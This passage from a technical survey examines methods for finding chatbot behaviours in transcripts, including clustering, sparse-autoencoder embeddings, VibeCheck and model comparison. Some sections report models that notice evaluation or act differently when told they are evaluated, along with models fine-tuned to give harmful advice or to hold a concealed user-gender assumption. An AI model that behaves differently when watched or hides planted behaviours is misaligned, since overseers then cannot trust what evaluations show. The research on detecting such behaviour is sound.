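The describer received responses without the user's turns, so it couldn't simply repeat the user's topic as a feature of the response, but it also couldn't detect faults that depend on the question. A reply that agrees with a user's mistake may look like a plain statement when read alone, and a safe adult drug dose looks safe even if the user asked about a child.

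To find the clusters most worth reading, the team had a language model rate how interesting each would be to a safety researcher. Some of the highest-rated clusters came from the thoughts:

- The model keeps track of how many tokens it can still generate.
- It considers whether a scenario is real or a role-play.
- It gets stuck in endless loops.

The team found that clusters with middling and low ratings also described coherent behaviour. Its published examples exclude any clusters that would reveal user information or that described idiosyncratic parts of Gemini's thoughts, so some of the strangest findings may be missing.

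The describer's instructions make it hard to tell which of these categories came from the transcripts. They include example features such as "Sycophantic response", "Displays evaluations awareness", "Hallucinates tool call" and "The model is depressed". The describer is told not to rely on these too heavily, but it still reads them before it sees any data. A cluster about sycophancy or awareness of being tested would therefore be weak evidence that the method can discover such behaviour unprompted. The examples also include "Roleplaying", "Very realistic" and "Very fictional", which are close to the cluster about whether a scenario is real. Token limits and endless loops are not among the examples, so those clusters are more likely to be discoveries. Even these could reflect the describer's prior, since it is also told to look for "novel or surprising behaviors". Running the describer without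 the examples would show how much they matter, but the team reports no such comparison.

The team also tested whether the features of a user's turns could predict what the model would think or say. It trained a logistic regression classifier for each of the 1,000 most common thought and response clusters. The table shows the five most predictable clusters of each type and the user feature that most strongly predicted each.

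| Piece | Cluster | F1 | Strongest user feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought | Age estimation | 0.78 | Gender identification |
| Thought | Exploration mode | 0.70 | Robotics |
| Thought | Detailed pose analysis | 0.60 | Character development |
| Thought | Game state analysis | 0.59 | Strategy guides |
| Thought | Comparative analysis | 0.53 | Questions about images |
| Response | HTTP status codes | 0.89 | External resources |
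| Response | Portuguese | 0.85 | Portuguese phrases |
| Response | Three-dimensional coordinates | 0.84 | Requests for voxel art |
| Response | Boxed final answer | 0.80 | Mathematical word problems |
| Response | Korean | 0.78 | Korean |

Most of these links are obvious, such as replying in Korean to someone who writes in Korean. The other clusters scored lower, and the team concluded that prediction mostly didn't work.

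A low F1 doesn't prove that the behaviour is unrelated to the user's request, because a rare behaviour can have a low F1 even when the classifier catches most cases. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 1,000 of 100,000 transcripts, and a classifier catches 800 of them but also flags 2% of the others, or 1,980. Its precision is 800/2,780, or 29%, and its F1 is 0.42. The describer may also have added noise. If it lists "uses bullet points" for one reply but omits it for a similar one because other features stood out more, the classifier has to predict the describer's choice as well as Gemini's behaviour.

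The team called the project preliminary and didn't compare the results with those of *Explaining Datasets in Words* or other methods. It likened its clusters to the features of a sparse autoencoder, which *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* uses to group texts. The team's method needs only the transcripts, but the features it finds aren't directly connected to the computation inside Gemini.

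### What models write without a topic

All these systems depend on what the texts are about. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, tried to remove almost all of the user's influence. They had 16 open-weight models from four families (GPT-OSS, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen) each continue 36 prompts with no particular topic, such as "Actually," or a few punctuation marks. They also removed the chat template, the formatting that marks text as part of a conversation. With the template in place, models often replied by asking what the user wanted.

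This produced 256,000 texts. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the 16 models, gave each text a broad category and a narrower one in its own words. There were 123 categories with at least 50 texts each, which together covered 98.6% of the texts that Kwon and Zou analysed.

The model families differed considerably even when the prompts had no topic. Programming and mathematics made up 52% of GPT-OSS's texts, while Llama's most common category was literature, at 9.1%. DeepSeek wrote about religion in 4.6% of its texts, and GPT-OSS in fewer than 0.05%. Qwen often wrote multiple-choice exam questions, which Kwon and Zou suggest may reflect its training data.

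The labelling instructions gave example categories, including mathematics, programming and literature. Religion wasn't among them, so the labeller didn't get that category from the list. The instructions also asked for the "discipline" of each text, which ruled out categories such as flattery or deception. Qwen's exam questions are a format more than a discipline, and they appeared mainly as a narrower category within education and as a separate region on a map of the embeddings.

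Kwon and Zou checked the labels by having Claude and Gemini models label about 33,000 of the texts again. Even after the researchers merged variants such as "sport" and "sports", all three labellers chose the same broad category for only 63% of these texts. The main differences between model families remained, including GPT-OSS's preference for programming and mathematics. The prompts also affected the topics, with openings that sounded like an article leading to more medicine and biology. The percentages therefore describe how the models continue these prompts, and may not reflect how they behave in ordinary chats.

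The most surprising behaviour was in text that the labeller never saw. In 6.8% of outputs, the model began repeating a phrase over and over, and Kwon and Zou cut the repeated part before labelling and studied it separately. Qwen did this in 10.3% of its outputs and DeepSeek in 1.9%. Some of Llama's repeated phrases contained links to personal social media accounts. Many of the models' links were invalid or invented, but one Llama output included Facebook and Instagram links that still worked in January 2026. A label such as "literature" or "programming" would not have shown that a model was giving out links to real people's accounts.

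## How embeddings and cluster counts decide which categories appear

A describer can name only the groups of texts it receives. In systems such as Clio, analysts choose the embedding and the number of clusters, which determine those groups before the describer labels them. Different choices can therefore produce different categories from the same texts, even when every label is accurate.

### Six replies and two embeddings

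Suppose a chatbot answers a question about a mole and a question about a loan, three times each. For each question, it refuses once, hedges once and flatters the user once. Two embedding models each turn every reply into a pair of numbers. The first number reflects the topic and the second reflects the manner of the reply, but embedding A places the topics far apart, while embedding B places the manners far apart. The replies and numbers are invented.

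| No. | Manner | Reply | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refuses | I can't assess a mole on your skin. | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 2 | hedges | It may be harmless, or it may not. | (0, 1) | (0, 4) |
| 3 | flatters | How wise of you to check your skin! Show the mole to a doctor. | (0, 3) | (0, 10) |
| 4 | refuses | I can't advise on loans. | (10, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 5 | hedges | The loan could suit you, or it could cost you more. | (10, 1) | (1, 4) |
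| 6 | flatters | What a shrewd question! Compare the total cost of each loan. | (10, 3) | (1, 10) |

The best k-means solutions look like this:

| k | Embedding A | Embedding B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | mole; loan | flattering; everything else |
| 3 | one topic stays whole, and the other loses its flattering reply | refusing; hedging; flattering |
| 4 | each topic splits into flattering and other replies | one of the three manners splits by topic |

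With embedding B and k = 2, refusals and hedges fall into one cluster, which a describer might call "avoids a clear answer". A developer interested in refusals would need k = 3. With embedding A, every k above 1 separates the two flattering replies, so changing the number of clusters can't make up for an embedding that gives too little weight to manner.

### Kleinberg's theorem

It would be convenient to have an algorithm that took only the distances between texts and returned the right clusters. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered three properties that seem reasonable for such an algorithm:

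- **Scale invariance:** multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the clusters unchanged.
- **Richness:** for every possible way of dividing up the texts, some set of distances leads the algorithm to return it.
- **Consistency:** if texts in the same cluster move closer together and texts in different clusters move further apart, the clusters stay the same.

Kleinberg proved that no algorithm has all three. If one did, then by richness some set of distances D would put all six replies in one cluster, and another set E would split them by topic. We can shrink every distance in E by the same factor until each is smaller than the matching distance in D. By scale invariance, the algorithm must still split the replies by topic. But we could also get the shrunken distances by starting with D and moving the members of its single cluster closer together, so by consistency the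 algorithm must return one cluster, which contradicts the split. Kleinberg also considered a weaker form of richness that leaves out the single all-inclusive cluster, but according to *On the Discrepancy Between Kleinberg's Clustering Axioms and k-Means Clustering Algorithm Behavior* (2017), this does not remove every contradiction.

Every clustering algorithm lacks at least one desirable property. k-means with a fixed k is not rich, because it can't return any other number of clusters. DBSCAN with a fixed radius is not scale-invariant, because doubling all the distances moves neighbours outside the radius.

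The theorem doesn't imply that all clusters are arbitrary. Consistency is its most disputed condition. If the members of a cluster move closer together, they may form two tight groups inside it, but a consistent algorithm would still have to return the original cluster. A hierarchy can report both the cluster and the groups inside it. *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues, 2026) proves that hierarchical versions of the three conditions are compatible. Infinitely many methods satisfy them and can disagree about much of the hierarchy, but they all include any group that is separated widely enough from the other texts. The choice of method therefore matters most where boundaries are vague, and Tamkin and colleagues found no clearly separate groups among Claude's conversations. The analyst also still has to choose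 which level of the hierarchy to read.

Kleinberg's theorem also takes the distances as given, so it has no bearing on the choice between embeddings A and B.

### Stability and silhouette checks

Analysts often choose k by checking whether the clusters are stable. In the procedure that von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering Stability*, describes, they make B slightly different versions of the collection, for example by drawing random subsamples, and cluster each version into k groups. They then compare every pair of results C_b and C_c. The distance d between two results is the share of texts that change cluster, once the clusters of one result have been matched to those of the other as well as possible. The average is the instability:

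Instab(k) = (1/B²) Σ_b Σ_c d(C_b, C_c)

With embedding A and k = 3, k-means has two equally good solutions, one that separates reply 3 from its topic and one that separates reply 6 from its topic. They differ on two of the six replies, so d = 1/3. With k = 2 there is one best solution, so an analyst who chose k by stability would pick 2 and get the two topics. With embedding B, k = 2 and k = 3 each have one best solution, so stability gives no reason to prefer the version that separates refusals from hedges.

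Raw instability tends to rise with k even in data that has no clusters, so analysts often compare it with the instability of scrambled data. K-means can also be stable at the wrong k, which is a harder problem. Von Luxburg gives an example with three groups, two of them close together. With k = 2 and enough data, k-means merges the close pair every time. In theory, if k-means always found its best solution, nearly every k would be stable in a large collection, because instability would come only from exact ties between equally good solutions, which rarely occur in real data.

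Because the actual algorithm can get stuck in a suboptimal solution, the check is more informative. If the data has two well-separated groups and k = 3, the algorithm may split one group in about half the runs and the other group in the rest. A describer would then report different subcategories depending on which group was split. Von Luxburg concludes that analysts should disregard completely unstable results, but doubts that the most stable result is always the best.

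The silhouette score measures how well each text fits its cluster:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the text's average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better. The two topic clusters have an average score of 0.80 in embedding A but −0.27 in embedding B, where the three manner clusters score 0.78. A silhouette score measures how well clusters fit an embedding, so even a score as high as 0.80 doesn't show that the embedding suits the question.

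### Selecting dimensions by name

In the example, an analyst interested in manner could delete the first number. Ordinary embeddings don't allow this because their dimensions aren't labelled. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* builds an embedding with labelled dimensions.

A "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, first processes the text, which any model or person may have written. At each token t, the sparse autoencoder converts the reader's internal activity xₜ into the strengths of 65,536 features:

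aₜ = σ(Wxₜ + b)

Training sets the numbers in W and b so that a few active features are enough to reconstruct xₜ approximately, and σ is a function that helps keep most strengths at zero. The text's embedding then records the highest strength that each feature reaches anywhere in the text:

vᵢ = maxₜ aₜ,ᵢ

A language model labels a feature by reading ten passages that activate it and ten that don't, then describing the difference, for example as "mentions of dogs".

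A user who wants to cluster texts by reasoning style types a phrase such as "step by step reasoning". The system keeps only the features whose labels are most similar to the phrase, and records only whether each one is present in a text. It then compares each pair of texts by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features they share divided by the number that at least one of them has. Finally, it groups the texts with spectral clustering, which works from these pairwise similarities.

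Suppose that three of the earlier replies have these features:

| Reply | Topic features | Manner features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | moles, skin | declining |
| 3 | moles, skin | compliments, exclamation |
| 6 | loans, costs | compliments, exclamation |

With all the features, reply 3 is more similar to reply 1 (2/5 = 0.4) than to reply 6 (2/6 = 0.33). With only the manner features, it is more similar to reply 6 (1) than to reply 1 (0).

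The researchers compared three embeddings on 1,000 written solutions to school maths problems. The first was an ordinary embedding. The second was instruction-tuned, so they could tell it in writing to represent reasoning style. The third used the 500 SAE features closest to "step by step reasoning". They scored each cluster by how many of its texts a language model assigned back to it using only the cluster descriptions. They preferred this to the silhouette score because a geometric measure may not reflect whether clusters are useful for exploration.

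| Embedding | Clusters | Texts assigned back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | time, distance and speed; money; counting objects | 42%, 94%, 98% |
| Instruction-tuned | time; money; counting objects | 52%, 98%, 88% |
| Selected SAE features | "first" and "then"; "so" and "since"; direct calculation | 75%, 55%, 73% |

Only the SAE clusters were about reasoning style. In the ordinary embedding, their members were only slightly more tightly grouped than a random sample, so clustering that embedding would probably not find them. But a person had chosen the subject, as with the summary questions in Clio.

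The researchers clustered film summaries using an ordinary embedding and an SAE embedding that kept all the SAE features. The ordinary embedding grouped the summaries by genre, such as war or crime, while the SAE embedding grouped them by how they began, for example with "A", the main character's name or "The story of". These SAE categories are unexpected, but few people would want them.

Keeping every feature therefore affects which categories appear. If an SAE has many features for sadness and few for surprise, the clusters may separate kinds of sadness before they separate sadness from surprise. On two collections of tweets labelled by sentiment and emotion, the researchers found no selection of features that recovered the labels. The ordinary and instruction-tuned embeddings didn't recover them either.

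### Comparing models and finding correlations

To compare one model's replies with those of several others, the system calculates for each feature i

Δᵢ = (share of the target model's replies with feature i) − (highest such share among the other models)

A language model relabels the 200 features with the largest differences and condenses them into at most ten hypotheses for the judge. The researchers compared this with two methods in which Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the differences between replies to each prompt. One method summarised the lists and the other clustered them. The table shows how many million tokens each method processed.

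| Comparison | SAE | Summarising | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three models with nine others | 3.5 | 25.3 | 27.5 |
| A fine-tuned model with its original | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| One model with and without a note about evaluation or deployment | 7.4 | 15.4 | 13.3 |

The saving is largest when comparing many models because the system can reuse each reply's features, while the other methods have to process the replies again for every comparison. SAEs still need more computation than ordinary embeddings.

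On average, the SAE hypotheses described larger differences, though Kempf and colleagues later disputed this advantage. In comparisons involving many models, the SAE hypotheses also passed the judge's check more often and applied to more of the target's replies. With only two sets of replies, the methods did about equally well on both measures. On films with known genres, asking GPT-5 for the main difference scored 0.90 out of 1, while the SAE scored 0.75.

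Grok-4's largest difference was that it offered further help 46.3 percentage points more often than GPT-5, the next highest. The clustering method found nearly the same difference, 46.1 points. Only the SAE method reported garbled characters in GPT-OSS-120B's replies, by a margin of 35.4 points, though the way the text was stored may have caused them. One verified finding was that Gemini 2.5 Flash used "The" to introduce a problem 18.8 points more often when a prompt told it that it was being evaluated, but this seems of little use to a developer.

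The same features can reveal properties that occur together. The measure is normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = ln[P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))] / (−ln P(i, j))

Normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) is 0 if two features are unrelated and 1 if they appear only together. The researchers looked for pairs with a high NPMI but dissimilar labels, which excludes pairs such as "dog" and "pet". Suppose 10 of 1,000 texts are in Croatian, and emojis appear in those 10 and in 10 others. Then NPMI = ln[0.01/(0.01 × 0.02)] / (−ln 0.01) = 0.85. A pattern in 1% of the texts can therefore have a high NPMI, whereas clustering might merge it into a larger group.

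To test this, the researchers planted Croatian texts full of emojis, explanations of baseball in slang, and conservative economic opinions in academic prose. The SAE method recovered the planted correlations. The researchers also gave a language model ten batches of 1,000 texts, 1% of them planted. It identified the baseball slang in all ten batches but the Croatian emojis in only one.

In a sample of the data used to train the model Tulu-3, the method also found that mathematical prompts tended to occur with a feature for "hope" in the replies, because many replies contained "I hope it is correct". The language-model method had missed this. The researchers then tested Tulu-3 on new prompts and found that it had learned the phrase and used it most on problems that had several parts and mentioned a character, including some coding problems. The creators of the training data had asked for the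 phrase, but may not have meant the model to learn it.

The last task was to search for texts with a given property. When the query described a model stuck in a repetitive loop, an ordinary embedding returned a text about corrupted memory, while the SAE returned texts that repeated themselves. The researchers compared the SAE with an OpenAI embedding, using a language model to expand the embedding's queries into example phrases. They scored the rankings by mean average precision, which is 1 if every relevant text comes before every irrelevant one. The SAE scored higher on chatbot replies (0.42 versus 0.37) and reasoning (0.41 versus 0.33), but lower on users' prompts (0.36 versus 0.41).

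### The features depend on the autoencoder

The data doesn't determine an SAE's features either. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. In one case, SAEs with about 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that recur account for most of the reconstruction of the model's activity, while the others mostly respond to rare details of wording. A rare verbal habit may therefore have its own feature in one SAE but not in another, so a search for unexpected behaviour could miss it.

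A pattern can also go unnoticed because the SAE has no feature for it. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* repeated the correlation test with a smaller SAE of about 16,000 features and recovered none of the planted patterns. The smaller SAE had no feature labelled as Croatian or Slavic. In the main SAE, about 4,000 of the 65,536 features had no description. The paper suggests this may be because Goodfire, the company that trained the SAE, had removed many harmful features, some of which a safety researcher might particularly want.

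### Clean clusters that match no category

In *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*, Dunn and Eida (2025) tested whether the usual evidence for a category would also support a false one. They studied grammatical constructions, which are patterns such as the passive. Linguists often test whether a language model knows a construction by training a simple classifier to recognise it from the model's embeddings.

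Dunn and Eida collected 100 English sentences for each of five constructions. They used embeddings from the language model Pythia 1.4b, both unadjusted and adjusted to reduce the influence of vocabulary. A classifier told the constructions apart with F1 scores of 0.79 to 0.93. They then used k-means to divide the sentences of each construction into two groups, and trained the classifier to tell those groups apart. It scored 0.93 to 0.99 in nine of the ten combinations of construction and embedding. In the other, k-means produced only one group, so they could not run the test.

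By this evidence, the false constructions were better supported than the real ones. Yet Dunn and Eida could find no grammatical difference between the groups. For example, "You can change the color of a control" was in a different group from a sentence about changing a layout.

The high scores are less surprising given how k-means works. With k = 2, it separates texts by a flat boundary halfway between two centres. The classifier, a logistic regression, also fits a flat boundary, so it would score well on almost any set of points that k-means had split in two. Testing on held-out sentences doesn't rule this out, because k-means had labelled those sentences too.

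Dunn and Eida also invented names for constructions, such as the "Pristine Exemplar construction". They gave GPT-4 six sentences that all had the same construction and asked it to pick the three that belonged to the invented one. GPT-4 nearly always picked three. Its decisions about whether to put two sentences together were 90% to 95% consistent across different examples. Some of this consistency may be automatic, because most pairs that appeared would have appeared only once and could not have been inconsistent. A hundred sentences form 4,950 pairs, but 100 prompts with six sentences each include only 1,500 pairings.

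The experiment relies on the linguists' judgement that the groups don't differ. The model may have separated the sentences by a real difference other than grammar, although sentence length alone did not explain the split. For chatbot behaviour too, a classifier's success at separating two clusters is weak evidence for a category. A stricter test is whether someone given only a cluster's description can pick out its members, as in the test on maths solutions.

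### Clustering by meaning and mechanism

Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, cluster texts by both what they say and how the model produced them. They have a model answer the same question 500 times. Each answer n has an ordinary embedding eₙ, which represents its meaning, and a list aₙ, which records how strongly each internal feature active on the question pushed the model towards the words of that answer. Answers to which the model assigns a higher probability get a larger weight pₙ.

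The method borrows its objective from rate-distortion theory, which studies the trade-off between compressing data and preserving its details. It looks for the clusters that minimise

L = H + β[γDₑ + (1 − γ)Dₐ]

with

- H = −Σₖ Pₖ ln Pₖ
- Dₑ = Σₙ pₙ‖eₙ − μₖ₍ₙ₎‖²
- Dₐ = Σₙ pₙ‖aₙ − mₖ₍ₙ₎‖₁

Pₖ is the total weight of cluster k, and μₖ₍ₙ₎ and mₖ₍ₙ₎ are the centres of answer n's cluster in the two lists. The rate H grows as the answers spread over more clusters. The distortions Dₑ and Dₐ measure how far answers lie from their clusters' centres, using squared distance for meaning and the sum of absolute differences for mechanism.

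The algorithm starts with one cluster, for which H = 0. Splitting it in half raises H to ln 2, or 0.69, so the split is worthwhile only if the second term falls by more than that. Later steps split or remove clusters by the same rule. β largely determines the number of clusters, which nobody sets directly. The number ranges from one when β is near 0 to one per answer when β is very large. The analyst also sets γ, which runs from 0 (only mechanism counts) to 1 (only meaning counts).

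Cho and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B who sang "If god was one of us", with γ = 0.5. The model named many different artists. With β = 0.5 there were three clusters, which reflected style more than the artist named. In one, the answers named solo singers and put the song title in bold. In another, they named bands and added extra details, and in the third, the formatting was plainer. With β = 0.75 there were five clusters, and the answers naming bands had split into those that listed the members and those that described the band by genre. With β = 1 there were nine. An analyst who wanted to know which wrong names the model gives would learn little from the three clusters at β = 0.5.

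Clusters with good silhouette scores for meaning could have bad ones for mechanism, and vice versa. In 94% of settings, the joint method had lower combined distortion than k-means applied to meaning or mechanism alone. This is a modest achievement, because the joint method minimises combined distortion and k-means used only half of the information.

Cho and colleagues got better evidence by intervening on the model. For each cluster, they took a typical answer, strengthened or weakened the five or ten features that had influenced it most, and measured whether the model's preference for that cluster's answers changed. Across the main settings, the correlation between the strength of the intervention and the change was 0.21 to 0.39 for the joint clusters, compared with −0.13 to 0.05 for clusters based on meaning alone. The joint clusters were therefore connected, though fairly weakly, to what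 drives the model's answers. The test requires access to the model's internal activity, so outside researchers can't run it on a closed chatbot.

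## Comparing two versions of a model: VibeCheck and the Gemini Flash Lite study

Two models' replies usually differ in many ways, most of them trivial, so an analyst needs a way to choose among the differences. VibeCheck keeps those that help identify which model wrote a reply, then checks which of them users like.

### VibeCheck

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that experienced users can often tell which chatbot wrote a reply. It calls the traits they recognise "vibes". Each vibe is an axis with a description of both ends, such as tone, from formal to friendly. A useful vibe should be clear enough for different judges to agree on it, separate the two models, and help predict which reply a user prefers.

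The describer, GPT-4o, reads 20 prompts with both models' replies, five prompts at a time, and proposes axes. Two cheaper models then act as judges. For each prompt and axis, the score v is 1 if model A's reply is closer to the high end, −1 if model B's is, and 0 if there is no clear difference. Each judge reads every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as 0. The average over all n prompts is the separability score:

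separability = (1/n) Σ v

VibeCheck drops an axis if the judges barely agree (a kappa below 0.2) or if its separability is below 0.05. It has no filter for users' preferences. Dunlap and colleagues assume that a describer told to find useful differences will propose ones that matter to users.

A simple classifier then uses the remaining scores to guess which model wrote each reply. The describer receives the pairs the classifier got wrong and looks for axes not yet on the list. This is a sensible way to get past familiar answers, because axes like "longer" and "friendlier" have already failed to explain those pairs. VibeCheck normally runs for three rounds.

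To compare VibeCheck with human readers, the researchers used an earlier study in which 200 people looked at answers from ChatGPT and from humans to the same questions. VibeCheck found eight of the ten differences listed in that study, though some matches are loose. For example, "cautious to give advice" counted as a match for "less bias and harmful information". VibeCheck missed that ChatGPT may invent facts, and that it sticks to the question while people change the subject. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that the describer overlooked these because it is a GPT model itself and they are weaknesses of GPT models. Invented facts are also hard to spot by reading, since a made-up book title looks much like a real one.

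### What VibeCheck added to a preset list

The main experiment used conversations from Chatbot Arena, where Llama-3-70B was about as popular as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus despite doing worse on standard tests. VibeCheck described Llama's replies as friendlier and funnier, with more formatting and examples and fewer comments on ethics. Users tended to prefer more humour, more formatting and fewer comments on ethics, which may explain part of Llama's popularity.

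For comparison, the researchers asked GPT-4o for ten common ways in which chatbots' outputs differ. This preset list is close to a direct measurement of the describer's prior, because GPT-4o was also the describer. Dunlap gives these results in the 2026 thesis:

| Axes | Correct guesses of which model wrote the reply | Correct guesses of which reply the user preferred |
|---|---|---|
| VibeCheck, one round | 68.7% | 60.0% |
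| VibeCheck, three rounds | 80.3% | 59.3% |
| Preset list | 72.1% | 61.1% |

Guessing at random would give about 50% in both columns. After one round, VibeCheck identified the models less well than the preset list did. After the later rounds, it was eight points ahead, so reading the replies revealed differences that the list lacked. But those differences did not help predict what users preferred. The paper's abstract gives 61% for predicting preferences, which in this table is the preset list's score. VibeCheck did slightly better than the list on writing tasks (62.0% versus 59.5%) and slightly worse on science, maths and coding (57.3% versus 58.4%).

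VibeCheck's other results on preferences are also weaker than they look. On maths problems that both GPT-4o and Llama-3-405B had solved, its axes identified the model 97.1% of the time and predicted the preferred answer 72.8% of the time. Always predicting GPT-4o would have been more accurate, because the language models that supplied the preferences chose its answer 76% of the time. On news summaries, VibeCheck predicted 61.4% of preferences, while always predicting the model that won more often would have been right 71.1% of the time.

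Even a vibe that predicts preferences may not cause them. Dunlap and colleagues point out that accurate replies may also happen to seem more engaging. They add that the cheap judges often make mistakes and that a second run can produce different vibes.

### From 1,000 pairs of replies to a list of hypotheses

Kempf and colleagues built on VibeCheck but left out users' preferences. They took 1,000 prompts from WildChat and collected one reply to each from both models. Their method then has four steps:

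1. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the describer, reads the two replies to a prompt and lists the differences, noting whether each trait is stronger in Model A or Model B.
2. A program replaces the model names with a neutral placeholder, embeds the differences and clusters them with HDBSCAN. Without the names, "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" can fall into the same cluster.
3. The describer reads each cluster and writes one hypothesis that a judge can test, such as "Provides short and concise answers".
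4. The program restores the names and assigns the hypothesis to the model that most of the differences in the cluster named. It discards the cluster if that model accounts for less than 65% of them.

Suppose a cluster contains 100 remarks about short answers. If 80 of them are about Model A, the hypothesis becomes "Model A gives shorter answers". If the split is 55 to 45, the method drops the cluster. Dropping such clusters removes noise, but it could also remove a real difference whose direction depends on the subject. For example, a new version that writes longer code and shorter small talk might show no overall difference in length.

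The judge, also Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads a prompt with both replies and decides which reply fits the hypothesis better, or that neither does. Its instructions leave out which model the hypothesis names. The judge first removes hypotheses that fail on the original 1,000 prompts, then tests the rest on 500 held-out prompts. Because the describer and judge are the same model, the judge may repeat the describer's mistakes.

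The researchers compared this method with the one from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, which looks for SAE features that are more common in one model's replies than in the other's. They changed the SAE method so that the reader model sees the prompt as well as the reply, because a reply like "Yes, you should do it" can be good or terrible advice depending on whether the user asked about helping a friend or hurting one.

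### Frequency and accuracy

For each of the n held-out prompts, the verdict J is 1 if the judge picks the model that the hypothesis names, −1 if it picks the other model and 0 if it picks neither. Kempf and colleagues use the verdicts to calculate two numbers:

frequency f = (number of prompts where J is 1 or −1) / n

accuracy a = (number of prompts where J is 1) / (number of prompts where J is 1 or −1)

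Frequency measures how often the behaviour appears. Accuracy measures how often the hypothesis identifies the right model when the behaviour appears. Guessing would achieve 50%.

Earlier work combined the two in one score, the share of prompts where the hypothesis is right minus the share where it is wrong. The right share is f × a and the wrong share is f × (1 − a), so

net difference = fa − f(1 − a) = f(2a − 1)

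Very different hypotheses can have the same net difference, as with the validity score in D5. On 500 prompts, two of them might look like this:

| Hypothesis | Applies to | Right | Wrong | Frequency | Accuracy | Net difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare but always correct | 50 | 50 | 0 | 10% | 100% | 0.1 |
| Universal but barely informative | 500 | 275 | 225 | 100% | 55% | 0.1 |

The evidence for the two differs greatly in strength. If the models did not differ, each verdict would be like a coin toss. The chance of 50 correct verdicts out of 50 would be almost zero, while the chance of 275 or more out of 500 would be about 1.4%. If a study tested 40 independent false hypotheses of the universal kind, the chance that at least one would get 275 or more correct verdicts out of 500 would be over 40%.

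VibeCheck's separability score is also a net difference, since it averages scores of 1, −1 and 0. Its cut-off of 0.05 therefore removes any behaviour that appears on fewer than 5% of prompts, even if only one model ever shows it. This cut-off is a serious flaw in a search for rare but dangerous behaviour.

### The risky-advice model

Two of the three experiments used model organisms, which are models that researchers fine-tune to have a known unusual behaviour so they can test whether a method finds it. One was a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Such narrow training can also make a model behave badly on other subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment.

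The table shows some of the hypotheses about the fine-tuned model. The net differences are calculated using the formula above. Three language models rated from 1 to 5 how interesting each hypothesis would be if true, and the last column gives the average rating.

| Method | Hypothesis | Accuracy | Frequency | Net difference | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% | 0.03 | 2.67 |
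| Language model | Gives much shorter replies | 94.2% | 82.6% | 0.73 | 1.67 |
| Language model | Often makes up facts | 71.3% | 39.1% | 0.17 | 3.33 |
| SAE | Gives counter-intuitive or potentially harmful advice, often oversimplified or overconfident | 96.5% | 17.2% | 0.16 | 4.33 |
| SAE | Promotes aggressive or rapid growth, often in business or finance | 82.4% | 3.4% | 0.02 | 3.67 |

Both methods found the harmful advice. The language-model method described it more directly, but its hypothesis applied to only 17 of the 500 prompts. The judge picked the fine-tuned model on all 17. The resulting net difference of 0.03 would have been below VibeCheck's cut-off.

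The interest ratings would not have put harmful advice at the top either, since the raters scored it lower than made-up facts. They gave 4.33 to an SAE hypothesis that the fine-tuned model uses more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences that encourage harmful actions. The wording of a hypothesis may therefore affect its rating as much as the behaviour it describes, and an analyst who read only the highest-rated hypotheses could miss a plain statement of the worst problem.

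Only the language-model method reported that the fine-tuned model's replies were shorter. The researchers confirmed the difference by counting tokens. The fine-tuned model's replies averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original. Anyone reading a few pairs would have noticed such a large change, so detecting it is not a demanding test of either method.

### The user-gender model

The other model organism was a version of Gemma-2-9b-it fine-tuned to assume the user is a woman without saying so outright. Neither method found this planted behaviour. Both reported that the fine-tuned model gave shorter, less detailed replies and sometimes repeated itself. The language-model method also reported that the fine-tuned model made up facts (72.0% accuracy, 26.5% frequency). These differences were real but were side effects of the fine-tuning.

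Kempf and colleagues then investigated why both methods had failed. The fine-tuning had worked, since the assumption appeared when they asked questions such as "What should I wear to a wedding?" But few of the WildChat prompts were likely to bring it out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how likely each of the 1,000 prompts was to elicit an assumption about gender, and only 57 scored 4 or 5 out of 5.

For each of those 57 prompts, the researchers collected 200 replies from both the original and the fine-tuned model. Both models assumed a female user in fewer than 7% of replies and did not differ significantly. The researchers then searched 19,855 WildChat prompts, found 513 with the top rating, and again saw no significant difference.

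These numbers show how little the describer had to work with. If a behaviour can appear on a share q of the prompts, and appears in a share r of the replies to those prompts, then n prompts will produce about

n × q × r

replies that show it. Even with r at 7%, this gives 1,000 × 0.057 × 0.07, or about four replies. The original model would have produced about as many, so the few examples would not have pointed to the fine-tuned model.

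If q is zero, the expected number is zero for any n, so a larger sample of the same kinds of prompt would not help. Nor would a better describer. An SAE would not help either, because the SAE in this study is applied to the activations of a separate Llama model as it processes the replies, not to those of the models being compared.

A few questions about clothes might have exposed the assumption, but an analyst would have had to suspect something about gender before choosing them. Kempf and colleagues recommend prompts aimed at behaviours of interest, but choosing those prompts also requires some idea of what to look for, which open-ended comparison was supposed to make unnecessary. An agent could instead choose prompts as it goes along.

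The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was unreliable on this behaviour as well. Two replies about packing for Morocco recommended modest clothing, "especially for women", but it labelled one as assuming a female user and the other as neutral. So even with better prompts, the method might have needed a better judge.

### Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite

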